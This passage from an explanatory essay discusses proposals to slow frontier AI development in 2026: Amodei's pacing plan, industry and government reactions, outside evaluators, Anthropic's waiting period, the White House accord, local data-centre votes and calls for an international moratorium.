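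He had thought that the pauses proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reached critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. This argument holds against Mechanize even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, because it depends only on when advanced AI arrives.

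Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step.

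Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI soon publicly agreed with him, and Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses 'very negative forces' warning over AI risks* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google also supported him. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing" but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent without demanding that rivals do the same.

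Competition remains a problem, although Zuckerberg's example is fair. A company that releases a dangerous agent early keeps the extra revenue, while an attack across the internet would hurt everybody, so the company's incentive to be careful is weaker than the public's.

Some executives and investors also suspected that the largest companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Amodei has a commercial interest too, since a slower race could benefit a company already near the front. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors pay more for companies they expect to grow.

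Even if all the AI companies wanted to slow down together, they might need permission from the American government, because their agreement could be illegal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies usually make them at their customers' expense. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών της τεχνολογίας*. More than 1,000 technology workers had already petitioned the government in August to support a coordinated slowdown, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

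AI companies would also need to know whether their rivals were really slowing down, which outside evaluators are meant to check. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, was to have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo can report unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, and it needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before it publishes what employees have told it. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of the access Sam Altman had promised. Evaluators with this access could probably tell a rival that OpenAI was keeping a promise to slow down, but they could not enforce the promise.

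### A speed limit

In late November Anthropic announced its own slowdown, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), it also began waiting 14 days before using a new leading model to help improve later ones, and said the wait might grow.

The effect of such a wait depends on how fast the company would otherwise move. If each new model takes 180 days, a 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent. If AI shortened the work to 7 days, the same wait would triple the total to 21 days. Amodei has suggested that the law might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow at most six generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait.

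The rule would therefore barely affect ordinary research but could greatly slow the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good imagined. It limits how often models can improve their successors but not how much better each successor can be. For now it also applies to only one company, which can abandon it at any time.

### What Washington could do

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Senator Goldwater made a similar prediction about supersonic airliners and was wrong, but AI is already far more useful than Concorde ever was.

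On the Monday, Trump wrote that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. If he was right about the government's power, fast AI development in the United States is a policy that a president who disagreed with it could try to change.

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits their companies to internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce it in court. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord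 states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord might make AI development safer, but it does not limit its speed.

Congress could go much further. Amodei's November proposals include the compulsory waiting period and government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. Representative Greg Casar told him that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", and has joined Sanders in proposing a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Neither Amodei's proposals nor the ban had become law by early December.

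In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that people can build it safely. Only the first has much to do with whether a pause is possible, and the other two are reasons not to want one. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible, so he evidently thinks that a single company can stop.

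In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. This is the right question because it separates fear of China from the wish for the technology itself. Mowshowitz also thinks America's lead is large enough to make fear of China a weaker objection to a pause than Amodei suggests. A large lead could allow a delay of months, but a permanent American ban would eventually erase any lead if China continued.

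### Data centres and the United Nations

Some American towns have more legal power over AI than the signatories of the White House accord chose to use. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. Political Wire, citing CNBC's count, reported that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

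A town can vote to stop a building on its own land, but the company can look for a site elsewhere, so the votes are more likely to move AI development than to stop it. They could still slow it if enough places refused, since good sites need a lot of land and electricity. Many of the opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution and were not trying to control AI, so a company that paid for its own power station and used less water might win some of them over.

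On 23 November, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He could not stop AI development himself, and his call alone did not slow it, because only governments can make such a framework binding. The United States and China matter most, since the leading developers are in those two countries. They have taken a small step in this direction with a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other.

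David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants "an immediate, indefinite, international moratorium" on developing more powerful AI. No group of governments has tried this, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether it would work.

Governments have jointly given up a profitable technology before. In Montreal in 1987 they agreed to limit the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and countries have since ended nearly all production of them. But chemical companies developed substitutes, so a country that complied lost very little. A country that gave up more powerful AI would have no substitute for it, and would want proof that its rivals had given it up too. Inspectors could find the largest data centres fairly easily, but they would also have to work out what the computers inside were doing.
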